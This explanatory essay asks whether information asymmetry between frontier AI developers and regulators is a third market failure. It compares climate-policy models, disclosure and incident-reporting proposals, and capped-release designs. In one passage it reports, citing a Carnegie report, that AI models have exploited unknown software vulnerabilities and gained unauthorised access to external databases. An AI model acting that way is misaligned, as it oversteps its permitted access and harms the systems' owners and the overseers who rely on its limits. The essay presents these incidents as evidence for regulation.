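# Information asymmetry between AI developers and regulators as a separate market failure

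## The two-failure model and what it assumes a regulator can see

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. In AI governance, the term usually refers to the gap in knowledge between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the public authorities that oversee them. A developer tests its own models, sees how its staff use them before release, and keeps the logs when something goes wrong. A regulator mostly learns what the developer chooses or is legally required to disclose.

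Economists say information asymmetry can cause market failure, where firms and customers each act sensibly for themselves but leave society worse off than it could be. Whether the information gap between AI developers and regulators is a separate market failure is disputed. If it is, it may need its own policy instrument, such as mandated disclosure, incident reporting or a public body that can test models itself. Otherwise, well-designed regulation or liability law might address it. The dispute is easiest to follow from climate economics, where a standard model explains policy by two market failures and largely leaves out what the regulator knows.

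### Pollution and research

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004), a discussion paper that the journal *Ecological Economics* published the following year, sets out this two-failure model. It begins with a factory whose owner pays for labour and steel, and so buys no more of either than the factory can use, but pays nothing for polluting the air and has no comparable reason to limit it. Other people bear the cost of the pollution, which makes it a negative externality. Policy can correct this by pricing pollution or limiting the amount. A tax equal to the harm done is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. The efficient level of pollution is usually above zero, because further cuts are worthwhile only until removing the next tonne would cost more than the harm that tonne does.

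New technology changes this calculation. A better scrubber lowers the cost of removing each tonne, so society can have the same clean-up for less money, or more clean-up than seemed worthwhile before. The second failure concerns the incentive to invent the scrubber. The inventing firm bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit, because rivals learn from the device and competition pushes its price below what it is worth to buyers. Patents only partly solve this problem. When others benefit from an invention without paying for it, economists call the benefit a knowledge spillover. It is a positive externality, so markets produce too little of the research that generates it. Jaffe and his co-authors concede that a firm joining a research race also takes expected profits from its rivals, which could in theory lead to too much research, but they read the empirical evidence as showing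 that spillovers dominate.

Clean technology suffers from both failures at once, which is why Jaffe and colleagues call it "doubly underprovided". Their argument is verbal, but a simplified version in notation shows how the failures compound. Suppose an invention would spare society harm worth V. Polluters will pay for it only in proportion to the share p of that harm that policy charges to them, and the inventor captures a fraction k of what the invention is worth to polluters. The inventor's return is therefore p × k × V. With no environmental policy, p is zero, so the return is zero however strong the patent. A full Pigouvian tax raises p to one, but the inventor still receives only k × V. A research subsidy can close the remaining gap, but without environmental policy it pays for inventions that no polluter has a reason to install.

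The name "two-failure model" is a simplification, because the model covers two sets of failures. The technology set also includes problems of adoption. Early users of a new device show later ones that it works, and manufacturers learn from each other's production experience, but those who provide this knowledge are not paid for it.

### Counting instruments

The link from two failures to two policies comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) fixed the outcome and solved for the policy, reversing the usual economic model, which starts with a policy and solves for its outcome. The settings of the policy instruments become the unknowns in a system of equations, and a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Economists now teach this result as the Tinbergen rule.

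A two-equation case shows what the rule requires. Say a government wants to bring emissions E down to E\* and research R up to R\*, using a tax t and a research subsidy s:

E = E₀ − a·t − b·s

R = R₀ + c·t + d·s

Here E₀ and R₀ are the levels without any policy, and a, b, c and d measure how strongly each instrument works. The tax cuts emissions and also raises research, because polluters look for cheaper ways to comply. With both instruments, the government can solve for t and s if ad and bc differ. The instruments are then "independent", meaning that they do not move emissions and research in the same proportion. Without the subsidy, the tax that achieves E\* produces research of R₀ + c(E₀ − E\*)/a, which would equal R\* only by chance.

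Stavins put the rule differently in an essay for Grist, an American environmental magazine: "Two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." He was objecting to a think-tank report that recommended up to $25 billion a year in public spending on energy innovation and, on his reading, offered it as a substitute for a carbon price. He replied that research support and carbon pricing are complements, and pointed to several modelling studies in which the combination costs less than either policy alone. In his paper with Jaffe and Newell, however, pricing emissions directly is typically the most important single element, and technology policy becomes expensive when governments use it instead.

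Stavins determines how many policy instruments are needed by counting market failures, where Tinbergen counted policy targets. Governments choose their targets, but the number of failures depends on how economists classify the world, so anyone who can establish a third failure can use this rule to argue for a third instrument. *More birds than stones* (Fischer, Hübler and Schenker, 2021) likewise states that an efficient outcome requires at least as many instruments as failures, and adds that limits on regulatory power often make the full set unavailable.

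### What a carbon tax needs to know

Jaffe and colleagues describe two information asymmetries. In the first, a technology's developer can judge its prospects better than outside investors can, so investors demand a premium and research loses funding. In the second, a builder or landlord decides how much to spend on insulation, but a later buyer or tenant pays the heating bill. If the buyer cannot tell how much energy the building saves, the builder cannot recover the cost of insulation and may not spend the money. The uninformed party is an investor in the first case and a customer in the second, and neither case involves a regulator.

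The paper treats the government as less informed than firms in one place, where it explains why a state might subsidise private research instead of doing its own. Firms may know better than officials which technologies will succeed commercially, so the paper proposes letting them choose the projects. That works well enough when firms have private knowledge about whether a product will sell, but it would be an odd remedy if what they knew privately was how much they pollute.

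The paper also discusses an information policy, the US Department of Energy's free energy audits for small and medium-sized companies, in which university engineering teams recommend money-saving projects. Companies adopt about half of the recommendations, so the paper concludes that ignorance is only part of the reason for non-adoption. The audits are a way for the government to inform companies, whereas in the AI debate companies would have to inform the government.

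A theory of environmental policy could leave out what the regulator can observe because a carbon tax requires officials to know surprisingly little. They do not need to know what it costs each firm to cut emissions. Those costs vary enormously, as Stavins stresses, but each firm can calculate its own, and a single price induces every firm to cut up to the same marginal cost. Officials do need an estimate of the harm per tonne, which is deeply uncertain, but firms share that uncertainty. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, recommend starting from a crude estimate and having an expert agency revise it as the science improves.

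Officials do need to know how many tonnes each taxpayer owes for. A unit of fossil fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so the government can tax the fuel instead of measuring the exhaust. Metcalf and Weisbach counted about 146 petroleum refineries in the United States, compared with 247 million registered motor vehicles. They calculated that the government could cover 80% of US greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points early in the supply chain. The inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, rely on the same regularity. Garg, Kazunari and Pulles (2006) write in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that combustion conditions are relatively unimportant for carbon dioxide, and that fuel quantities and average carbon content give fairly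 accurate estimates.

The regularity has limits even within climate policy. Emissions of methane and nitrous oxide from combustion depend on the equipment and how its operators run it, so they vary between installations and over time. Using an average figure for these gases introduces large uncertainties, and Garg and colleagues recommend detailed models or measurements at the plant instead. Imports are also difficult, because a border tax requires facts about a foreign factory's technology and energy sources that customs officers may struggle to get. Metcalf and Weisbach propose presuming average emissions for that kind of product and letting any firm prove that its own are lower, which puts the burden of proof on the party that has the information.

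### The same model applied to AI

The first failure applies fairly easily to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, compares many potential AI harms to pollution and tobacco because society may bear costs that the developer does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a typical market failure and adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, use the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought it. Similarly, a biased risk-assessment tool in a criminal court hurts defendants more than the court that paid for it. They also point out that a harm may be too large for any company or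 insurer to cover.

How much developers underinvest is less certain. The 2025 report conceded that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, so the case rested on theory and on evidence from other industries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest too little because others benefit from its safety work without fully compensating it. If this is right, the frontier developer is the one that underinvests, but the result comes from a game-theoretic model and nobody has yet measured it in the market.

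The spillover problem in the climate model also applies to AI safety research, which produces mostly methods and ideas that other companies can copy far more easily than a factory. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), there is strong reason to suspect that spillovers and large upfront costs leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, and public grants remain essential. Safety research would then be underprovided for both of the reasons in the climate model. Developers do not pay for all the risk they create, which reduces demand for safety methods, and much of a new method's value goes to others rather than its inventor. The standard economic remedy would be to charge developers for the risk and subsidise the research.

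A charge needs a unit, and the nearest thing AI policy has to a tonne of carbon is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, required developers to report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like fuel, compute is practical to measure and check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods of measurement exist, that developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A regulator could apply the charge at data centres, much as a carbon tax can be applied at refineries.

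Compute has no fixed relation to harm. The California report finds that it has limited predictive power as a proxy for risk, since it leaves out how companies distribute a model and how people use it. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same number of operations, so any threshold soon goes out of date. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it surveys starts from training compute, and that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing that a finished model does when it runs. In this respect, risk from AI is more like methane emissions than carbon dioxide emissions, because so much depends on the equipment and how people operate it.

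*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a literature in which some researchers defend compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with measures closer to the risk. It also notes that training compute is easy to measure but may track risk badly, while statistics on how people use a released model may track risk well but be hard to obtain. Developers hold much of that usage data on their own servers, so a regulator that wanted to tax AI risk accurately would have to rely on the developers it taxes to report the data.

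Taxing compute instead would not solve the problem, even if the rate were right on average. Unlike a fuel tax, which rewards the behaviour society wants, burning less fuel, a compute tax would reward developers for training smaller models. It would not reward careful testing or better security, because neither changes the tax owed.

### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and facts nobody has

Economists divide the problems that asymmetric information causes into two kinds. Adverse selection arises from hidden facts. One side knows something about itself before the parties agree on terms, and terms suited to the average case attract the wrong participants. For example, a government might invite developers to submit their models for voluntary testing. Companies with reassuring internal results would come forward, but a company whose model gave its own testers real help with a biological weapon would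 stay away, so the government's sample would look safer than the industry.

Moral hazard arises from hidden conduct after the terms are in place. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety policy that staff will review what AI agents do inside the company. A rival then announces a launch date, and the developer moves half the reviewers to product work. The policy's wording has not changed, so a regulator who sees the document but not the staffing has no reason to react. The regulator needs some way to observe the work as it goes on, or a penalty tied to results, because extracting a fact that already exists would not help much.

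Both ideas assume that the developer knows what the regulator doesn't, which is often doubtful with AI. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that measuring the safety of an AI system may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company may therefore spend too little on precautions in good faith, while a regulator that cannot assess the risk may be too strict or too lax. The paper proposes that companies, regulators or both invest more in measurement to reduce "these information asymmetries". But when neither side knows the risk, there is no asymmetry between them, and the problem needs a different treatment.

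*Withheld information* means facts about a model's capabilities or risks that its developer has and the regulator lacks, such as an unpublished test result or the log of an internal accident. *Missing information* means facts that nobody, including the developer, has established yet, such as whether a model would behave the same way after a year of unsupervised work. A disclosure law can bring out withheld information, but developers cannot disclose missing information until someone does the research. Once published, that research is useful to every developer and government, whether or not they paid for it. This is the same problem as the second failure in the climate model, and the standard remedy is a research subsidy.

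Developers have some control over whether information is missing or withheld. A company can leave a question open by not running the test, and a rule that penalises bad results without requiring the test gives it a reason to do so. Still, the distinction narrows the argument for a third failure. The two-failure model already covers missing information, as research that markets undersupply, but it does not cover withheld information. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much developers know and do not disclose.

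## The case for a third failure with its own instrument

The case for a separate policy on withheld information usually starts from regulators' need for information to do their job. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson call information "the lifeblood of regulatory policy". They quote a 1950 ruling in which the US Supreme Court described an agency's power to get information from "those who best can give it" and who are "most interested in not doing so".

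*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the same metaphor to AI. Its 24 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, want regulation to have three parts: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They warn that a regulator who does not understand the technology may pick the wrong target, choose an ineffective rule, or cause unintended harm. To improve visibility, governments could request or require disclosure from companies, audit them, or protect employees who report safety problems. They think governments could start on this immediately, but would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities.

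*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three goals for reports from developers: to make people in government and industry aware of new risks, to push developers towards safer practices, and to help policymakers regulate. These goals depend on different readers. A developer that learns of a dangerous capability in a rival's model can tighten its own safety policy before it trains a similar one. A developer that expects outside experts to read its test results has more reason to test properly. Officials who learn that a model has new biological capabilities can bring in national security experts, who may propose further tests. The paper therefore proposes sending information about risks, incidents and safeguards to government, independent experts and developers that also file reports. Only government would see commercially sensitive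 details such as training methods.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* follows the principle "trust but verify". Because developers understand their models better than officials do, the state would rely on them to explain how they manage risk and would make sure that outsiders could check the explanation. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, takes this approach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on implementing such laws, describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

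### Why a developer might keep bad news to itself

These writers discuss governance more than market failure, but their claims together make an argument for a third failure. Regulators need to measure risk to set a tax or standard, but the developer holds much of the evidence and gains by withholding bad news. Research subsidies and conduct rules don't remove that motive, so addressing it requires a separate instrument.

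The need for a measure is the least controversial part of the case. Anderljung and colleagues point out that every administrative penalty depends on adequate information, and training compute, which regulators can check fairly easily, predicts harm poorly.

A tax on expected harm gives a developer a motive to withhold information about risk if the tax is based on the developer's own report. Suppose a regulator charges $1 million per unit of expected harm. A developer that reports 60 units when the true figure is 100 saves $40 million, and doubling the charge doubles the saving. It saves as much tax by making a model look one unit safer as by actually making it one unit safer, and the first is probably cheaper. An oil refinery taxed on its sales has the same motive to understate them, but inspectors can check its report by metering the fuel.

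Developers have reasons to withhold information even without a tax. Kolt and colleagues mention trade secrets, damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits, and the fear that rivals will not disclose anything in return. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson add, in the working paper *Securing Truth for Power*, that officials can use what one firm discloses to regulate its whole sector. A candid developer would therefore raise its rivals' costs as well as its own. This also makes it hard for a sector to keep information from regulators, because any one company can reveal it.

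A research subsidy would pay a developer to learn more about its models, but it would not change what the developer saves by understating their risks. It might even widen the information gap between developer and regulator, since a developer with better tests has more results to withhold. A rule that requires testing has a similar weakness if the developer can keep the results from the regulator.

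The California report draws historical evidence from the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while funding public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

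Both cases are weaker evidence for mandatory disclosure than they first appear, because governments could have acted on public science. Robust independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General formally accepted the link in 1964, but the first regulation, in 1966, still required only a one-line warning on the packet. ExxonMobil's projections agreed with those of independent academics. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the delay. AI regulators may depend on companies more heavily, however. A university can study smokers or the atmosphere without a company's permission, but it cannot test an unreleased model that the company keeps on its own servers.

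### Disclosure, incident reports and public testing

An information instrument is a policy meant directly to inform the regulator or the public, rather than to limit conduct or fund safer technology. Advocates mostly propose mandated disclosure, incident reporting and public evaluation capacity. All three can reveal information that developers withhold, but they differ in how much they help produce information that no one has yet.

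*Mandated disclosure* requires a developer to hand over facts it already has, such as test results and descriptions of its safeguards. According to the California report, this should be fairly cheap, because companies already produce much of the information for internal use. Disclosure does little about facts the developer doesn't have. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a user who found, years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, that typing the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A disclosure law could hardly have revealed that at launch.

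Disclosure can also widen the information gap. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Legislators could also require the tests, but they would then be regulating conduct, and disclosure would start to look like part of an ordinary safety rule rather than a separate instrument.

*Incident reporting* requires a developer to tell an authority when something goes wrong. It could also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection with more than 2,000 reports by 2024, excluded near misses because it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. A mandatory system would mainly address withheld information, since the company already has the logs. It could also produce some information that no one had before. One developer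 may treat a failure as a quirk of its own model, while an agency that receives similar reports from four companies can see a shared flaw. Users can also report problems that neither the developer nor the regulator knew about.

An incident reporting system spares officials from having to list every possible harm in advance, but it depends on people choosing to report. The California report notes low compliance even with some mandatory systems, including those for reactions to vaccines, and suggests that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to fix. This is a difficulty for the third-failure argument, which mainly concerns bad news that companies want to keep quiet. Legal protection for people who report can help, and so can confidentiality, as in the aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator.

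*Public evaluation capacity* means government staff, computing resources and legal access for testing models independently of their developers. It addresses both kinds of information, because government testers can repeat a developer's test to check the published result and can also run tests the developer never thought of or preferred not to run. This requires skilled staff, and Anderljung and colleagues worry that a regulator without enough expertise will end up serving the industry it oversees. Much of this work is also publicly funded research, which the two-failure model already recommends, but the power to inspect a company's system and check its claims goes beyond that model.

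Whistleblower protection would support all of these policies, because an employee can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. Anderljung and colleagues and the California report both recommend such protection.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Advocates also argue from timing, because policymakers face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. But waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make harm impossible to prevent.

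Both mistakes have precedents. The European Commission published its first draft of the EU AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that now underlie a great many AI products. Legislators could still change a draft, but Anderljung and colleagues warn that premature rules may be hard to change once in force.

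The California report uses internet security as its example of waiting too long. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that infected between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had already identified the weaknesses it exploited, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and did not address the network's insecure design, which was still in place when the network became commercial.

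An information instrument partly solves this problem, because a government can adopt one before it knows what other rules it wants. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this might be worth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and that the harm will be 100 if it is dangerous and nobody regulates it. A strict rule would prevent the harm but impose a loss of 40 on society whether or not the models were dangerous.

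Regulating now costs 40 and doing nothing costs 30 on average, so a government that had to choose today would do nothing. If it could first learn whether the model was dangerous, it would impose the rule only when it was, at an average cost of 0.3 × 40 = 12. The information is therefore worth 30 − 12 = 18, and a reporting law that provides it is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

This assumes that the evidence arrives before the harm. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of causing harm before the evidence arrives. The average cost of waiting for evidence rises to 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 21, which halves the value of the information, to 9. If the harm is large enough, the government should regulate at once and keep collecting evidence to improve the rule later.

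The second version of the calculation may now be more accurate. According to *Trust but Verify*, once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns in the year since California passed SB 53. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and such incidents will probably become more frequent and serious as capabilities improve. The Carnegie report therefore treats SB 53 as a first step that should inform stronger policies, not replace them.

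### Is information a target or an input?

None of this shows that a third market failure requires a third instrument. The Tinbergen rule requires at least as many instruments as policy targets, and information may not be a target. The California report itself describes transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal for policy". If regulators want information only to reduce harm, the target is reducing harm, and information is a means to it.

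The two equations from the climate model make the difference clear. Let E now stand for expected harm from AI, R for safety research, t for a charge on risk and s for a research subsidy. Add a number v between zero and one for the share of the risk that the regulator can observe, and suppose that the charge works only on that share:

E = E₀ − v·a·t − b·s

R = R₀ + v·c·t + d·s

The government still has two targets and two instruments. When v is zero, the charge has no effect, and the subsidy alone can meet both targets only by chance. When v is above zero, a solution exists under the same condition as before, that ad and bc differ. For example, a regulator that sees half the risk can double the charge to compensate.

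On this reading, regulators need information from AI developers to enforce their rules, much as a tax office needs to know what people earn. An income tax would raise very little without that information, so many governments require employers to report wages. Economists usually treat this reporting as part of running the tax, not as a remedy for a separate market failure.

The equations make the regulator's task look easier than it is, because they assume that developers don't change the hidden half of the risk in response to the charge. Doubling the charge on visible risk would encourage them to move risky work out of sight, for example by using models more within the company (internal deployment). Better visibility would then do more good than a higher charge, but it would still be an input rather than a third instrument.

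Kolt, one of the main advocates of reporting, does not count a third failure either. In an earlier law review article on large-scale AI risks, he attributes the market's underinvestment in safety mainly to competitive pressure and to harms that fall on outsiders. He also mentions an information problem, but it affects customers. Programmers may be unable to judge whether AI-written code is secure, so they will not pay more for a safer tool. He discusses how regulators can get accurate information later in the article, as a question of regulatory design.

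Defenders of a separate instrument can reply that people other than regulators also use the information, and that many of their decisions do not depend on an AI law. In the calculation above, information was worth 18 only because the government acted on it. If the legislature were deadlocked, or had already decided to regulate regardless of what it learned, it would have been worth nothing there.

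Courts need evidence to decide who should pay for an injury. Lawsuits eventually exposed tobacco companies' internal research, but only after decades of illness. Investors need to know about a risk before they can price it. Researchers who learn of a flaw in one system can look for it in others, since a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models. If a model has just learned to exploit a weakness in a hospital's software, the hospital needs a warning that day, whatever rules apply to the developer. Governments also need to know what they are getting when they buy AI systems.

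This is a good reply to the claim that information is useful only for setting a tax or standard, but it makes it harder to count withheld information as a third failure. A benefit that many people receive without paying the company that supplies it looks very much like a knowledge spillover, which is already the second failure in the climate model. On that view, withheld information would be a special case of the second failure.

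A subsidy, the usual remedy for a spillover, would work badly here. Inventors need payment because inventing is expensive, but a developer with an alarming test result has already paid for the test. Most of what it would lose by publishing is what it gains from other people's ignorance, such as sales to customers who would have gone elsewhere or the avoidance of a fine. To buy the result, a government would have to cover those losses, so it would pay the most to the company with the worst news. Ordering the company to disclose is cheaper and doesn't reward it for having something to hide. Disclosure can do real harm by exposing trade secrets or helping an attacker, but restricting who reads the report can reduce that harm.

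The case for a separate instrument is therefore stronger than the case for a third failure. A legislature can require developers to report withheld information without first settling how economists should classify it. It may have good reason to pass that requirement before a tax or a safety standard, because courts, researchers and emergency services can use the reports while legislators debate the other measures.

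## The case for solving the problem inside the design of regulation

On the rival view, developers do know things regulators do not, but this gap is a constraint on regulation, like a small budget, rather than a separate market failure. A regulator should therefore choose a rule that works despite the gap.

This way of thinking is older than AI policy. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a government should control an activity by setting a price, such as a pollution tax, or a quantity, such as an emission limit. He left the reason for regulating, which might be a market failure, outside the scope of the paper. He then treated what firms know and the planner does not as a reason to prefer one instrument to the other.

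### Prices or quantities

A planner who knew every cost and benefit could regulate air pollution with either a quantity order or a price. Let q be the cleanliness of the air, B(q) its benefit to society and C(q) its cost to firms. The best level, q\*, is where marginal benefit equals marginal cost. The planner can order q\* directly, or announce the price p\* = B′(q\*) = C′(q\*) and let profit-seeking firms choose q\* themselves.

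Weitzman then writes the cost as C(q, θ), where θ is unknown to the planner and often only the producer will find it out. Ideally the planner would publish a schedule with a different price or quantity for every θ, but Weitzman thinks this would be too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. The planner has to pick one price or one quantity and will be somewhat wrong either way, so the useful question is which mistake does less harm.

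Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarise his answer: quantities are better when marginal costs are relatively flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large swing in output. With straight-line curves the comparison fits in one expression. If marginal benefit falls with slope b, marginal cost rises with slope c, and the planner misjudges marginal cost by s, then a price does better than a quantity by

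s²(c − b) / 2c².

When b and s both equal 1, a steep cost curve (c = 2) gives the price an advantage of 0.125, while a flat one (c = 0.5) gives the quantity an advantage of 1.

Firms have a reason to mislead the planner about their costs under both instruments, but only before the rule takes effect. After that, Weitzman argues, they cannot disguise the facts as long as the planner can accurately monitor output (under a price) or operating costs (under a quantity). That condition is hard to meet for AI because the output that matters is harm. Weitzman describes a similar difficulty with an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. Recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground may be impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a given anti-pollution technology, so a price starts at a disadvantage. A regulator that cannot measure the risk from an AI model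 might likewise control something it can count, such as the number of people with access to the model.

### An optimistic developer

Guerreiro and colleagues apply this idea to AI in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. Each user gains u from the AI system, and the developer, a monopolist, charges u for it. Each additional user slightly harms every household, including those that don't use the system, as when AI-driven social media polarises public opinion.

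One more user does harm h to each household and χh to the developer, so the total harm to society is (N + χ)h, and release is worthwhile only if u is at least that large. An unregulated developer compares u only with its own share of the harm, χh. The paper also assumes that developers expect a lower h than the regulator does and do not change their minds merely because the regulator disagrees.

Suppose an untested system has u = 10, N = 100 and χ = 1, and harms its own users no more than everyone else. Society expects h to be 0.12. The social cost per user is then 101 × 0.12 = 12.12, so releasing the system would leave society worse off by 2.12 per user. An unregulated developer with the same estimate would still release it, because it would count only its own 0.12.

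The textbook remedy is a tax on the developer equal to the harm households actually suffer. A developer that expects 0.12 now faces the full 12.12 and holds the system back. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that when both sides share the same beliefs, this tax also leads the developer to test and withdraw systems exactly as society would want.

Liability fails when beliefs about h differ, because it deters only a developer that expects to have to pay. A developer that expects h to be 0.05 foresees a cost of 101 × 0.05 = 5.05 per user, even though it will be liable for all the harm. It expects to keep 4.95 of the 10 that each user pays, so it goes ahead with the release.

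Raising the rate is an imperfect fix. Double damages would be barely enough to stop this developer, which would foresee a cost of 201 × 0.05 = 10.05. They would also stop a better system for which everyone expects h to be 0.06. Society should want that system released, since it costs 6.06 per user, but its developer would face 12.06. No multiple would deter a developer that expects no harm at all. To set the right rate, the regulator would have to know what each developer believes.

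### Why a tax in advance invites false reports

The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A charge of 100 × 0.12 = 12 per user makes release unprofitable whatever the developer believes. A tax can therefore work well in the second period, when the only choice is to release or withdraw. The regulator charges nothing for a system it wants on the market and takes all the revenue from one it wants withdrawn.

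The tax goes wrong in the first period, when the developer decides how many people to test the system on. In the model, a larger beta test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but each tester also adds to the harm, so there is a best size for the test.

A few more invented numbers illustrate the conflict. Suppose that a test on μ of the 100 households gives a clear result with probability √(μ/100), and that both periods matter equally. A clear result will show that h is either 0.04 or 0.14. The system is worth releasing if h is 0.04 but not if it is 0.14. Society puts the chance that h is 0.04 at 20%, so its average estimate of h is 0.12. The developer puts that chance at 90%, so its average estimate is 0.05.

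If the result is good, each user in the second period is worth 10 − 101 × 0.04 = 5.96 to society, or 596 over 100 households. Society gives that a 20% chance, so it values a clear result at about 119. Each tester costs it 2.12. It should therefore choose μ to maximise

119√(μ/100) − 2.12μ,

which gives a test on about 8 households. A developer that pays the 12 per user loses about as much on each tester, but it is so confident of good news that it values a clear result at about 536. It would "test" on all 100 households.

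Guerreiro and colleagues derive a surcharge on optimism that would bring every developer back to the right size of test. But the regulator cannot observe optimism, so it would have to calculate the surcharge from the beliefs developers reported. In this example, an honest optimist testing on 8 households would owe a surcharge of about 118 on top of the ordinary charge, more than the 80 it would earn from those households. If it claimed to be as worried as the regulator, it would avoid the surcharge and could go back to testing on everyone.

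### A capped test, then a decision

In the paper's solution, the regulator stops asking the developer. If the regulator thinks a system is safe enough, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it permits a test on a limited number of users, 8 households in the example. After the test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. If the test produces no information, the expected cost is still 12.12 and the developer must withdraw the system.

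The quota reaches the optimum because, without a tax, every developer in the model wants a larger test than the regulator does. Each tester brings in 10, and the developer bears only about a hundredth of the harm. All developers therefore fill the quota exactly, whether they are very or only slightly optimistic, and the regulator can calculate the quota from its own estimates.

The advantage comes from the hard limit, not from avoiding taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated all the revenue of any developer that departed from the right test size, but such a tax would effectively be a quantity limit. They also find that the policy still works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it does, and when users overlook the harm a product does to them.

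Financial regulators already use something similar. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try out products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted such "sandboxes". Developers may also limit a release on their own initiative. The paper cites Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. In the paper's model, though, a developer that chooses the size of its own test makes it too large.

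Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so their "optimum" is what the regulator believes is best. Their result shows that a regulator can reach it without knowing what developers think, but not that the regulator's beliefs are right. If the developer's estimate of 0.05 was the better one, the cap keeps most households from a system that would have been worth 4.95 per user.

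### When the developer knows facts

The private information in this model is a belief about the AI system's risk, not a fact about the system. The developer and regulator honestly disagree about the risk, which neither has measured, and everyone sees the test results. The regulator never learns the developer's belief and doesn't need to. The model is good support for the design view, but it omits the case that worries advocates of a third failure, in which the developer hides an alarming result.

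Now suppose the developer knows from its own tests that h is 0.05, while the regulator still expects 0.12. Under a tax on realised harm, the developer again expects to pay 5.05 and releases the system, but this time that is the right decision. If the developer knows that h is 0.20, it expects to pay 20.2 and holds the system back without being ordered to. The tax leaves the decision to the developer, which knows the risk, and this is part of the appeal of liability.

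Guerreiro and colleagues accept this, writing that such taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about risk, and courts can enforce payment. They see America's reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs as suited to that situation, and Europe's bans and sandboxes as suited to one in which the two sides disagree about risk.

However, a developer with good evidence and a developer with misplaced confidence will both say that the risk is low, and both are willing to release under full liability. To choose between a tax and a capped test, the regulator therefore has to see the evidence and judge how well founded the developer's confidence is. The information gap that the capped test seemed to make harmless still matters when the regulator makes this choice.

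Withheld facts are also a problem in the capped test, because the model assumes that the results are public. Withholding all results matters little if approval requires them, since a developer with good results will show them and one with bad results gains nothing by hiding them. Selective results are harder to deal with. A developer that knows its system goes wrong mostly for teenagers can recruit adults as testers and truthfully report few problems. To prevent this, the regulator would need to choose the testers or have access to the logs. Supporters of the design view would call such access a condition of approval and advocates of a third instrument would call it mandated disclosure, but both would be asking for much the same law.

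### When a limited release is itself dangerous

In the model, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a test on 8% of households does 8% of the damage of a full release. The paper allows for very large values of h, including catastrophes, but it still multiplies them by the number of users. Some of the harms people fear most from AI don't rise in proportion to use. A single user who got real help with a biological weapon could do as much damage during a test as after a full release.

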